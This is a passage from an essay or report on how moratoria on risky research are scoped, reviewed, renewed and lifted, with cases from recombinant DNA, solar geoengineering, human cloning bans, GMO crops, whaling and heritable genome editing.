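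Rules this detailed could fail to match the actual risk. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone. They used a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan regards the breach as initially inadvertent. Ullrich destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was technically inferior and less safe. NIH certified the original plasmid that July.

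Better evidence about the hazard came in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This met the other exit condition in the 1974 letter, at least for the most widely used host. NIH proposed looser guidelines in September but did not issue them until December 1978, a year and a half after the workshop. In between, it held further scientific meetings on viruses and plant diseases, heard witnesses at two public meetings and considered 170 written responses to a later draft.

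The 1978 revision generally lowered the required containment and exempted the least risky experiments. It also made later changes much quicker. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an official made the final decision. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, a strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

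NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. A clean record under strict containment is weak evidence of what would happen without it. Relaxing the rules a step at a time made the record more informative, because each step exposed people to slightly less controlled work before NIH took the next one.

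### What the process left out

The working groups at Asilomar had a mandate to assess biohazards, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains. Scientists had also worried in 1973 about misuse of the new techniques, but Herzog and Parson point out that the safety rules did not cover deliberate misuse, such as making a dangerous virus. Nor did the rules cover human genetic engineering, which newspapers and magazines had been discussing widely since the early 1970s, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows.

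The public was largely absent too. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a watchdog group. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, doubted that their profession could regulate the work wisely by itself and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

Leaving out the ethical questions, which no experiment could have settled, probably made this moratorium much easier to end. But other people raised those questions later, in settings less convenient for the scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for its own six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA.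 After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. This is only one case, but it suggests that the scientists could have involved outsiders earlier without losing their research.

In 1980, leaders of three religious denominations wrote to President Carter that no government body was adequately overseeing genetic engineering. Their letter helped prompt a presidential commission's report on the subject. By 1984, the rules written for bacteria also covered patients, and that year the NIH committee set up a working group on human gene therapy.

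Private companies were another gap, because the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money for the research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house. Most biotechnology firms followed the guidelines anyway. Herzog and Parson think the firms were eager to look prudent and avoid tighter laws.

Restrictions tied to funding could still apply widely, because the guidelines covered any molecule made with federal research money. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He broke the guidelines and, more seriously, the rules protecting human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

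### Solar geoengineering

Most of the leading recombinant DNA researchers could meet in one chapel in California and agree to restrict their own work. A moratorium on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) requires agreement among states, and the proposed ones depend heavily on an exemption for research.

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted Decision X/33. It invites governments to consider preventing geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate science, proper consideration of the risks and "transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". Small-scale scientific studies are exempt under certain conditions, but the decision doesn't define "small-scale" by area, quantity or effect.

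People disagree about whether this is a moratorium. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* treats it as a non-binding call for countries to consider adopting one, and reports that none has done so. ETC Group (2024) calls it the geoengineering moratorium and argues that countries allowing experiments could be violating it. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) reports that the parties reaffirmed their earlier decisions at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024. SRM360's reading seems right, because it is hard to violate an invitation to consider something. But campaigners have used the decision to press for restrictions, and its political scope is now wider than its legal scope.

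Later proposals, which SRM360 compares, mostly keep the exemption for small outdoor experiments.

| Proposal | Suspended | Left open | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Overshoot Commission, 2023 | Deployment and experiments that risk significant harm across borders | Small outdoor experiments | Scientific justification and adequate governance |
| European Commission's chief scientific advisers, 2024: EU moratorium | Deployment and large experiments | Small outdoor experiments | Scientific and political consensus |
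| The same advisers, 2024: global agreement | Deployment and large experiments | Small outdoor experiments | Not specified |
| Non-Use Agreement, proposed by academics in 2022 | Deployment, all outdoor experiments, public research funding, patents | Privately funded indoor research | Not specified |

SRM360 classes the Non-Use Agreement as a ban in practice, because its supporters describe no way of lifting it. That is fair, and the agreement would also stop most of the research that could change anyone's mind. Between 2023 and 27 July 2026, lawmakers in 37 US states and in Congress also proposed bans, many of them inspired by the "chemtrails" theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the population. Tennessee was the first state to pass one. SRM360 sees little practical effect from these bans, because the outdoor spraying their sponsors want to stop isn't taking place.

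It is unclear whether a moratorium on deployment would help research. SRM360 thinks it might, by reassuring the public that experiments won't slide into deployment. Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* (2025) questions whether the lack of a moratorium is what holds research back, and warns that the word makes the activity sound undesirable. The pause on recombinant DNA research gives SRM360's view some support, but those researchers chose to pause and did not have to negotiate a treaty first. Geoengineering research hasn't done very well without rules either. Herzog and Parson found in 2016 that funders had avoided major programmes, while a few small experiments went ahead with private money, under unclear regulation or in secret, and mainly aroused opposition.

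Just Security proposes a norm that solar geoengineering "deployment is premature", which states, funders and researchers could each declare for themselves. The case against a negotiated moratorium is that its supporters have different motives and would disagree about its scope, its duration and whom to bind. Some want to stop solar geoengineering forever, some want good rules before anyone uses it, and some want political cover for research. The states most likely to deploy irresponsibly could refuse to join or insist on weak terms, so the moratorium might restrain only those who were already careful. Negotiations would also take years, and funders might hold back research until the talks ended.

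The other main worry is that nobody could lift the moratorium, because governments would first have to agree on what counts as effective control. Just Security cites commercial whaling, where a pause pending an assessment of whale stocks became a de facto ban. Blackburn had the same worry about an open-ended cloning moratorium. A fixed term would reduce this worry too, as Just Security partly concedes.

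A norm against premature deployment could start at once, and researchers could attach their own limits to it, such as a maximum quantity of material or a promise to do nothing irreversible. It would not require anyone to define when deployment stops being premature. Just Security counts this as an advantage, because scientists cannot answer that question yet. But a government that wanted to deploy could announce that the time had come, and others would have no agreed test to hold it to. The norm looks like a reasonable way to protect research for now, but it postpones setting that test, the hardest part of designing a graded moratorium, until governments may have stronger interests in the result.

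### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create mirror bacteria, which nobody could make at the time. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, and the scientists feared that immune systems might fail to stop them. They wanted the restriction to stay in place unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

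The group set the scope mainly by the goal of the research. It wanted funders to refuse projects aimed at making a mirror bacterium, but it did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may make longer-lasting drugs. Some of the evidence about the danger can come from that research and from studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without anyone building the organism.

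The difficult cases are the intermediate steps. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help produce mirror-image drugs but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. If a moratorium covers only the finished organism, most of the useful chemistry stays open, but a laboratory could legitimately assemble nearly everything it needs to make one. A moratorium that also covers the ribosome gives more warning but stops some valuable work years before anyone could build a mirror cell.

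## Expiry dates, reviews and renewals

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not propose an end date. Lawmakers often set one with a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless they renew it. A careful drafter also schedules a report before that date, so that the people deciding on renewal have new information to consider.

Moratoria have no standard term. Laws and proposals on cloning have mostly used terms of three to five years, and in 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing.

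### The draft Cloning Prohibition Act of 1997

President Clinton's proposed moratorium on human cloning is a good model, although Congress never enacted it. The draft in the Clinton Presidential Library's *Cloning [2]*, a file of White House papers, would have banned somatic cell nuclear transfer intended to place the product in a womb or create a human being in any other way. Violators would have faced a fine of $250,000 or twice their gain, whichever was greater.

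Section 8 applied the ban only to transfers performed within five years of enactment, so the ban would end unless Congress extended it. Section 9 required the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report to the president within four and a half years on the state of the science, the ethical and social issues, and whether to continue the ban.

This left Congress only six months to hold hearings and pass a new law. An earlier report would have given legislators more time but would have covered less of the evidence. The draft also sensibly authorised the commission to continue for the full five years. Clinton sent the draft to Congress in June 1997, so a law passed that summer would have required a report around the start of 2002, after the commission's ordinary charter ran out in October 2001.

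The default determines whether a ban's supporters or its opponents have to win a vote. To continue Clinton's ban, supporters would have needed to pass a bill in both the House and the Senate, then get the president's signature or override a veto. Opponents would have needed to stop the bill at only one of these steps. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, which is how opponents stopped S. 1601 in 1998.

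A rival bill, H.R. 922, had the reverse default. It would have barred federal funding for research that used nuclear transfer to make human embryos, and it required a review by the National Research Council within five years. The funding ban had no expiry date, so ending it would have required another law, whatever the reviewers concluded. When neither side has 60 senators, the default usually stands. If 55 senators favoured a ban and 45 opposed it, the 45 could block the renewal of a temporary ban. If opinion later reversed, 45 supporters could keep a permanent ban in place against a majority of 55.

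A memo in the same file, apparently written for groups lobbying to protect research, described the five-year sunset in Clinton's draft as an advantage and the lack of one in H.R. 922 as a defect. The reason given was that public opinion had already changed on artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies.

California did enact a version of the model. A 1997 law banned cloning a human being for five years, with a repeal date of 1 January 2003. In 2002, after an advisory committee had reported, the legislature made the ban on cloning a child permanent and separately endorsed stem cell research, including work with cloned embryos. The expiry date worked as intended, since legislators got advice and made a decision before it arrived.

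### Seven moratoria and their clocks

The table compares six moratoria on biological research or its uses with the one on commercial whaling.

| Moratorium | Original term | Renewals | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fetal research, 1974 | Until a commission reported, due in four months | None | Time to write ethical rules | Lifted in 1975, but some work stopped again when a review board lapsed in 1980 |
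| US funding for research that destroys embryos, fiscal 1996 | One year | Every year | Moral objection to destroying embryos | Still in force in fiscal 2025 |
| Israel: cloning a person or creating one from modified eggs or sperm, 1999 | Five years | 2004, 2009, 2016, 2020 and apparently 2024 | Time to study the issues; later, unsafe methods and unsettled ethics | Apparently in force until May 2029 |
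| Australia: embryo research and cloning, 2002 | Three years for one limit; no expiry for the main bans, but a review within three years | None | Time to write rules for using spare embryos | The limit expired in 2005; parliament allowed cloning for research in 2006 |
| Switzerland: growing genetically modified crops, 2005 | Five years | Five | Waiting for research; later, waiting for a new law | In force until the end of 2030 |
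| US drug regulator: heritable embryo modification, fiscal 2016 | One year | Every year | Moral and safety objections | Still in force in fiscal 2025 |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | No expiry, but a review by 1990 | None needed | Uncertain whale numbers, risk of extinction, cruelty | In force |

### Fetal research and the missing committees

In 1974, after press reports that the National Institutes of Health had supported research on fetuses, Congress barred research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion, unless the research was meant to help the fetus survive. The moratorium lasted until a new national commission made its recommendations. It is often described as a four-month moratorium, but four months was the commission's deadline to report.

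The commission did better than either side expected. According to Cook-Deegan, scientists feared that it would overreact to the protests, while their critics feared a whitewash. Once its members looked at actual projects, they agreed on criteria. Researchers had to treat fetuses the same whether the mother planned an abortion or planned to carry to term, and they could do only work that might benefit the fetus or posed minimal risk. Most fetal research could continue on those terms, and the government lifted the moratorium in 1975.

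The commission knew that fixed rules would sometimes block good research, so it also recommended a review board that could allow exceptions. The resulting regulations barred the government from funding research on in vitro fertilisation unless this board had reviewed it. The Ethics Advisory Board began work in 1977 and found some of this research acceptable, but the health secretary never adopted its recommendations. The board closed in 1980, after its budget had gone to a new presidential commission. Because its review was still required, a process meant to allow exceptions became a de facto ban on government funding, which lasted until 1993 although no one had voted to forbid the research.

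In 1985, Congress imposed another moratorium on fetal research, pending advice from a congressional bioethics committee. The committee operated for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without reporting. The moratorium continued until Congress lifted it in 1993, at Clinton's urging.

Blackburn was therefore right to fear that opponents could prolong an open-ended moratorium by delay. If a moratorium can end only with a committee's report or approval, opponents can extend it by leaving the committee unfunded or its seats empty. Clinton's cloning draft avoided this problem because the ban would have expired even if the commission never reported.

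### Budget clauses that expire every year

Since fiscal 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the annual law that funds the health department. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research, and for research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more risk than the rules for fetuses allow. It is formally temporary because it expires every year, but Cook-Deegan thought the yearly expiry was an accident of budget procedure and that the amendment's supporters clearly intended a permanent ban on funding.

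The restriction lapses each year unless Congress renews it, but in practice this has made little difference. The people who draft a spending bill generally start from the previous year's text, and when Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the old terms. Opponents of the clause therefore have to remove it from a bill that Congress must pass to keep the health department running.

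Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, two years after the clause took effect. That greatly increased the potential value of embryo research, but Congress kept the restriction. Presidents changed its effect by interpreting it differently. George W. Bush allowed funding in 2001 for work on stem cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama extended this to newer lines in 2009. The government could pay for research on the cells, but not for destroying an embryo to obtain them. Herzog and Parson call such distinctions artificial, cumbersome and morally suspect. They report that the restrictions did the most damage to early-stage research, which is too far from a product to attract private money.

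A second budget clause, from fiscal 2016, requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat any application involving an embryo with an intentional heritable modification as never received. Under US drug law, a sponsor may start a human trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Under the clause, those 30 days never begin. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing these applications, a trial might have gone ahead because nobody was allowed to stop it.

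The FDA cannot examine such a proposal even to reject it. The clause also covers the mitochondrial treatment that Rubinstein proposed in 1995, because its effects are heritable. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. This was a deliberate choice, but Congress had not commissioned a report to inform it. Neither budget clause has a scheduled review, so the yearly deadline does not produce new evidence.

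### Israel: a moratorium renewed for a quarter of a century

The stated purpose of Israel's law, as enacted in January 1999, was to set "a prescribed period of five years" without certain genetic interventions, in order to examine their moral, legal, social and scientific aspects, according to the text in Global Lawyers and Physicians' *Middle East*. The law banned cloning a person and creating one from eggs or sperm with a permanent, intentional genetic change, but it did not ban cloning for research.

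The Knesset, Israel's parliament, missed the first deadline for renewing its human cloning law. Traubman's *Comprehensive coverage* reports that the Knesset's science committee began discussing an extension in November 2003, only weeks before the law expired. The committee wanted a permanent ban, as Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years* (2004) describes, but the health and science ministers pressed for another five years and got them. The renewed law appeared in the official gazette on 31 March 2004, about three months late. The law's purpose also changed, and the amended text of the Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) begins with the aim of preventing reproductive cloning.

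The next renewal, in October 2009, was late again. The Jerusalem Post's *Anti cloning law renewed for 7 years* quotes the committee's chairman, Meir Sheetrit, complaining that the government was "asleep on the job". Anyone who had tried to clone a person during the gap would have gone unpunished. The government asked for a five-year extension, but the committee chose seven years. Scientists had persuaded its members not to make the law permanent by arguing that researchers might avoid even permitted cloning work if they feared a later ban would stop them from finishing it. Sheetrit said that cloning people would be wrong even if it became safe, so evidence of safety would not have persuaded him to end the ban.

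When the Knesset renewed its ban on human cloning in 2016, it also redefined cloning to cover every possible future method, according to Harkov (2016) in *Clone wars*. The first version of the bill would have lasted three years, but the final one ran until 2020 and passed by 31 votes to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*.

A further renewal extended the law to 29 May 2024. In February 2024, the Israeli government's *הצעת חוק איסור התערבות גנטית (שיבוט אדם ושינוי גנטי בתאי רבייה)* (2024) proposed extending it again, to 31 May 2029. The bill would also ban making a person from genetically modified cells other than eggs and sperm, which the government admitted was still only theoretical. An advisory committee had recommended extending the law by five years, and by no less than four.

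The government's explanation is one of the better arguments for a renewable ban. The government found no scientific or ethical breakthrough since the last renewal that would protect children born from these techniques, and no international agreement on the ethics. But it thought an acceptable method might appear within four or five years, so it preferred a short extension to a permanent law. The extension appears to have passed, since the minutes of a Knesset science committee meeting on 1 July 2024, *פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2024), treat the law as current a month after the old expiry date.

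The same minutes show weaknesses in the reviews. The advisory committee had submitted its 2021 report, but the Knesset had no science committee at the time and so did not discuss it. The law also lets the advisory committee approve studies under a research exemption, but an official told the meeting that it had not yet approved any, so after 25 years the exemption had produced no evidence to review.

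### Australia: a review without an expiry date

In December 2002 Australia's parliament banned the creation of cloned human embryos for any purpose. It also let researchers use spare IVF embryos under licence, but work that would damage or destroy embryos could use only those created before 5 April 2002. This cut-off was meant to discourage clinics from making extra embryos for research while officials wrote the rules. The cut-off had a sunset clause and expired on 5 April 2005, making it the only restriction compared here that ended simply because it reached its expiry date.

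The main bans had no expiry date, but the laws required an independent review, with a report due within three years. A committee chaired by John Lockhart, a former judge, delivered the report in December 2005. The committee recommended letting researchers create cloned embryos under licence and study them for up to 14 days, while keeping the ban on placing one in a womb.

The government initially opposed the change, and the ban on research cloning would have continued without a new law. Prime Minister John Howard then let members of his party vote according to conscience. Kay Patterson, who had been health minister when parliament passed the original laws, introduced a bill based on the report. The Senate approved it by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006. A tied vote fails, so the bill would have been defeated if one of its supporters in the Senate had switched sides. The House of Representatives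 approved it by 82 votes to 62 in December.

Australia's review produced a larger change than any of Israel's expiry dates, even though the ban would have continued if parliament had done nothing. The Lockhart committee's deadline and legislators' freedom to vote as they chose both helped. Such a default also matters less in a parliament where a bare majority can pass a bill than in the US Senate. But the comparison is slightly unfair to Israel, which had never banned cloning for research. Both countries still ban cloning a child. Australia also still forbids heritable genome editing, though its parliament allowed licensed mitochondrial donation in 2022.

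### Switzerland: new reasons for an old moratorium

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains that the moratorium does not cover field trials or the sale of modified food and animal feed. Researchers could therefore gather at least some of the relevant evidence during the moratorium, which was not possible for the cloning studies Blackburn wanted.

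The Swiss government funded a national research programme on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants, and in 2010 parliament extended the moratorium by three years so that it could consider the results. In 2012 the programme reported finding no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification, though it expected only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament then extended the moratorium to the end of 2017, and later to 2021 and 2025.

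The reasons given for the Swiss moratorium changed over time. In 2021 the environment minister, Simonetta Sommaruga, opposed exempting new techniques such as genome editing because there was little experience with many of their uses. According to the campaign site GMWatch, she also argued that consumers and the industry wanted farming without genetic modification and that this gave Swiss products a competitive advantage. Her successor, Albert Rösti, defended the repeated extensions by saying that older methods of genetic modification had not delivered what their supporters promised, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. These may be good reasons for a country to avoid modified crops, but studying ecological risk would not resolve any of them.

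By 2024 the main reason for extending the Swiss GMO moratorium was that the government hadn't finished writing the replacement law. Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024) describes a plan to cover the gap with a short extension, which later grew to five years. Swissinfo reported that the lower house voted for the five-year extension by 153 to 42 to avoid a legal vacuum. In June 2025 parliament gave its final approval, extending the moratorium to the end of 2030.

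The Swiss government opened a consultation on its draft law for new breeding techniques in April 2025 and planned to send a bill to parliament in early 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser rules for plants bred with these techniques, and scienceindustries, the Swiss chemical and life sciences industry association, complained in *New breeding methods* (2026) that Switzerland's rules were still much stricter. Switzerland may therefore refine its moratorium to treat some edited plants separately, though this would come more than twenty years after the original vote.

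### Whaling and the vote needed to lift a ban

The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits. In 1982 its members set all commercial limits to zero by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Abstentions don't count, so 24 votes would have been enough. The moratorium took effect in 1986, and members agreed to reassess it using a scientific report due in 1990.

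The report concluded that whalers could sustainably hunt some stocks under quotas, but the commission's members declined to lift the moratorium until they had a system to ensure that whalers obeyed the limits. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. In 1994 the commission accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but talks on inspection and enforcement deadlocked in 2006.

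The demand for enforcement had some basis. In the 1960s the commission had ignored its own scientists and set limits that were far too high, so a finding that a quota would be safe did not show that whalers would respect it. But many opponents also objected to killing whales at all, and better inspection would not have satisfied them. They also no longer needed a majority, because the share of votes that could keep whaling legal before 1982, a little over a quarter, has since been enough to keep the moratorium.

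The review date did not help the side that the evidence favoured, because the moratorium continued unless three-quarters of the members agreed to change it. If it had expired in 1990, its supporters would have needed the same majority to renew it, and they might not have had it. A lapse could have been disastrous for the depleted stocks if nobody had agreed on safe limits for the other stocks.

The countries most determined to hunt whales continued anyway. Norway used its right to object to the decision, and Japan used an exemption for scientific research to kill thousands of whales. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the treaty. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

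The moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea had a similar history. Herzog and Parson report that an expert panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm. By then most governments had come to oppose dumping for other reasons, and in 1993 they adopted a ban to be reviewed only every 25 years.

### Is repeated renewal a failure?

Laws with sunset clauses in other areas also tend to be renewed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two lapsed in 2020. John Finn, who studied antiterrorism laws in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), doubted that expiry dates had produced much serious reconsideration. Expiry dates have had more effect in Texas, where a standing commission reviews state agencies before they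 are due to expire. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others, but it has kept most of those reviewed.

None of this evidence gives a reliable renewal rate for research moratoria. Spying powers and state agencies have organised defenders inside government, whereas a suspended line of research may have organised opponents. Israel and Switzerland have together renewed their moratoria about ten times and never let one end for good, but the cases best known for repeated renewal are not a random sample.

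Renewal can also be the right decision. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators can decide again once they know more. Sometimes they learn that the danger remains. Nobody has shown that cloning a human being would be safe for the child, so Israel's lawmakers would have been foolish to permit it in 2009 or 2016 just to show that their sunset clause was genuine.

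A run of renewals is evidence about the chance of learning, q in the small model. If each term had an even chance of producing evidence that would end the moratorium, five renewals in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 10% per term, they would happen 59% of the time. So five renewals are poor evidence of bad faith, but they suggest that the moratorium was never likely to end soon, either because the science was slow or because the decision depended on something else.

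The reasons given at each renewal help to tell these explanations apart. Israel's government has relied on much the same facts about safety each time, and they are still true. Swiss politicians asked for research, received a reassuring answer and then gave different reasons for renewal. Supporters of the Dickey-Wicker amendment object on principle. Congress was never waiting for a finding, and calling the restriction temporary mainly obscures that objection.

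Even a justified renewal has drawbacks. Researchers and investors can't tell whether a field will open in five years or fifty, and Israel twice went months without a law because its parliament was late to renew its ban. Legislators could prevent such gaps by letting an expiring ban continue for up to six months once someone has introduced a renewal bill. The extension would have to be limited, or opponents of the research could keep the ban going by introducing a bill and never voting on it.

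## What must be shown before lifting: heritable genome editing

Some moratoria have substantive exit conditions, which are findings that someone must establish before the suspended activity can begin. Legislators who set an expiry date, by contrast, decide when to revisit a question but not what should change their minds. Scientists and ethicists have been proposing and revising exit conditions for heritable genome editing since 2015. Most versions require that editing be safe and that society accept it, but both requirements have proved hard to define.

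### From a summit statement to the first edited children

In December 2015 the organisers of the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing wrote that "it would be irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use (use to start a pregnancy) until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers set no numerical safety standard and did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) argues that everyone should have understood the statement to rule out clinical use anywhere for the time being.

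In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies replaced the two conditions with a list of ten criteria for a clinical trial. Under some of these, doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, only if the parents had no reasonable alternative, and only by changing a gene known to cause the disease into a version that is common and harmless. The others required credible data on risks and benefits, close supervision, follow-up over several generations, and safeguards against editing for any other purpose. The committee also asked for continuing public participation, but did not require consensus. Participation was much easier to achieve than consensus, because a government can arrange it whatever people think of editing. Some commentators complained that the committee had weakened the 2015 standard.

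In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A court later revealed a third edited child. He Jiankui served three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

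The experiment failed the 2017 criteria. The girls faced no inherited disease, and there are safer ways to avoid HIV. Lander and colleagues cite evidence that losing CCR5 raises the risk of complications and death from some other infections, such as West Nile virus. They also note that several scientists apparently knew about the work and did too little to stop it.

People drew opposite lessons from the case. Days after the announcement, the organisers of the second summit called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", a set of steps from the laboratory to clinical use. Four months later, Lander and 17 others called for a moratorium.

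### The 2019 proposal

The 18 signatories included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, who had led the call to pause recombinant DNA research in 1974. They wanted every government to pledge publicly not to allow clinical use for an initial period. After that, a government that met three further requirements could permit a particular use.

| Requirement | What would meet it | Who decides |
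|---|---|---|
| Initial period with no clinical use | The passage of time, perhaps five years | Each government, by its own pledge |
| Public notice | Perhaps two years' notice of a specific use, with international discussion | The government gives notice; an international body convenes the discussion |
| Justification | Evidence on safety, effectiveness, long-term effects and medical need, and an ethical assessment | The government, after a transparent evaluation |
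| Broad societal consensus | Wide agreement both on editing in general and on the specific use | National authorities |

Only the first requirement is met simply by waiting, and the five years are a minimum. After that, clinical use would stay off limits unless a country acted to allow it, and a country could also choose a permanent ban. If governments had made the pledge in March 2019 and one had given notice as soon as the five years ended, it could have approved a first use in March 2026 at the earliest. Governments did not take up the pledge, although the director of the US National Institutes of Health backed it.

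The moratorium's narrow scope allowed scientists to keep editing embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody placed one in a womb, and doctors to keep editing patients' body cells. This avoids most of Blackburn's objection to the cloning moratorium, because the research that produces evidence about safety can continue.

Some American researchers had been following a stricter, unwritten rule. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in US academic laboratories, and that a team at Columbia University may have broken it in 2026. That rule was bad if the aim was to eventually decide based on evidence, because nobody could have met the safety condition while following it.

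Lander and colleagues rejected two other arrangements. They thought drug regulators alone would not be enough, because regulators assess a treatment's safety and effectiveness and have no mandate to ask whether using it is wise. They thought a treaty would be too rigid, and cited an attempt at UNESCO to outlaw human cloning that failed partly because countries disagreed about cloning for research.

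Each government would decide for itself whether the conditions for lifting its moratorium had been met. An international panel would publish reports, perhaps every two years, and other countries could object during the notice period, but none could veto the decision. A government that hoped to attract fertility patients or biotechnology companies could declare its own conditions met, and only the prospect of embarrassment would restrain it.

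### Who would need it?

Lander and colleagues wanted a high bar for medical need in the early years. Most couples who know they carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing IVF embryos and transferring only unaffected ones. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, for example, on average three-quarters of their embryos will not develop the disease.

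Embryo testing cannot help couples whose embryos would all be affected. This happens when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene for a recessive disease, or when one parent has two faulty copies of a gene for a dominant disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which put the number of births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. There are more such couples where a disease is common. There may be 200 in India for beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

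These last two estimates come from an international commission that the US and British academies set up after the He Jiankui affair. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), sorts possible uses into six categories and describes a pathway to clinical use for the first and a small part of the second.

| Category | Use | Could it be among the first uses? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious single-gene disease that all of a couple's children would inherit | Yes |
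| B | Serious single-gene disease that some of their children would inherit | Only if a quarter or fewer of their embryos would be unaffected and at least one cycle of IVF with testing had failed |
| C | Less serious single-gene conditions | No |
| D | Diseases influenced by many genes | No |
| E | Changes unrelated to inherited disease, including enhancement and resistance to infection | No |
| F | Single-gene conditions that cause infertility | No |

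He Jiankui's experiment belongs in category E. The scheme refines the restriction in advance by setting out which uses would come first if anyone lifted it. The commission wanted an international body to assess any move into a new category. It also said that no country should allow even category A until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones, which it judged they could not yet do.

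The line inside category B is hard to maintain. Current methods work best at or soon after fertilisation, days before a clinic can test the embryo for the disease, so doctors treating a couple in category B would have to edit some embryos that don't need it. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the embryo-editing company Preventive, would start with couples who have no unaffected embryos. She told Undark that if editing proved safe, it would be reasonable to extend it to couples with few embryos to choose from. She compares treating all the embryos to giving preventive HIV drugs to healthy people at high risk.

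A long moratorium does limited harm overall because very few couples qualify for category A, though those couples may lose their only chance of having a healthy child related to both of them. Lander and colleagues argue that routine genetic screening before conception would prevent far more disease, because most children with severe genetic disorders are born to parents who did not know they were at risk.

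The small numbers also make a limit to medical uses commercially unattractive. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, dismissed the idea that disease should come first because so few couples need editing to avoid it. He showed a slide describing germline modification as "only for enhancement". He is right about the numbers, and they are a reason to doubt that companies would stop at category A, but they don't show that enhancement would work. Lander and colleagues give the example of a common variant of the gene SLC39A8, which lowers the risk of high blood pressure and Parkinson's disease but raises the risk of schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and obesity.

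### What would show that editing is safe?

The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and the cell then repairs the break. Human embryos repair these breaks badly and can lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In mid-2026, two teams reported results from base editing in human embryos.

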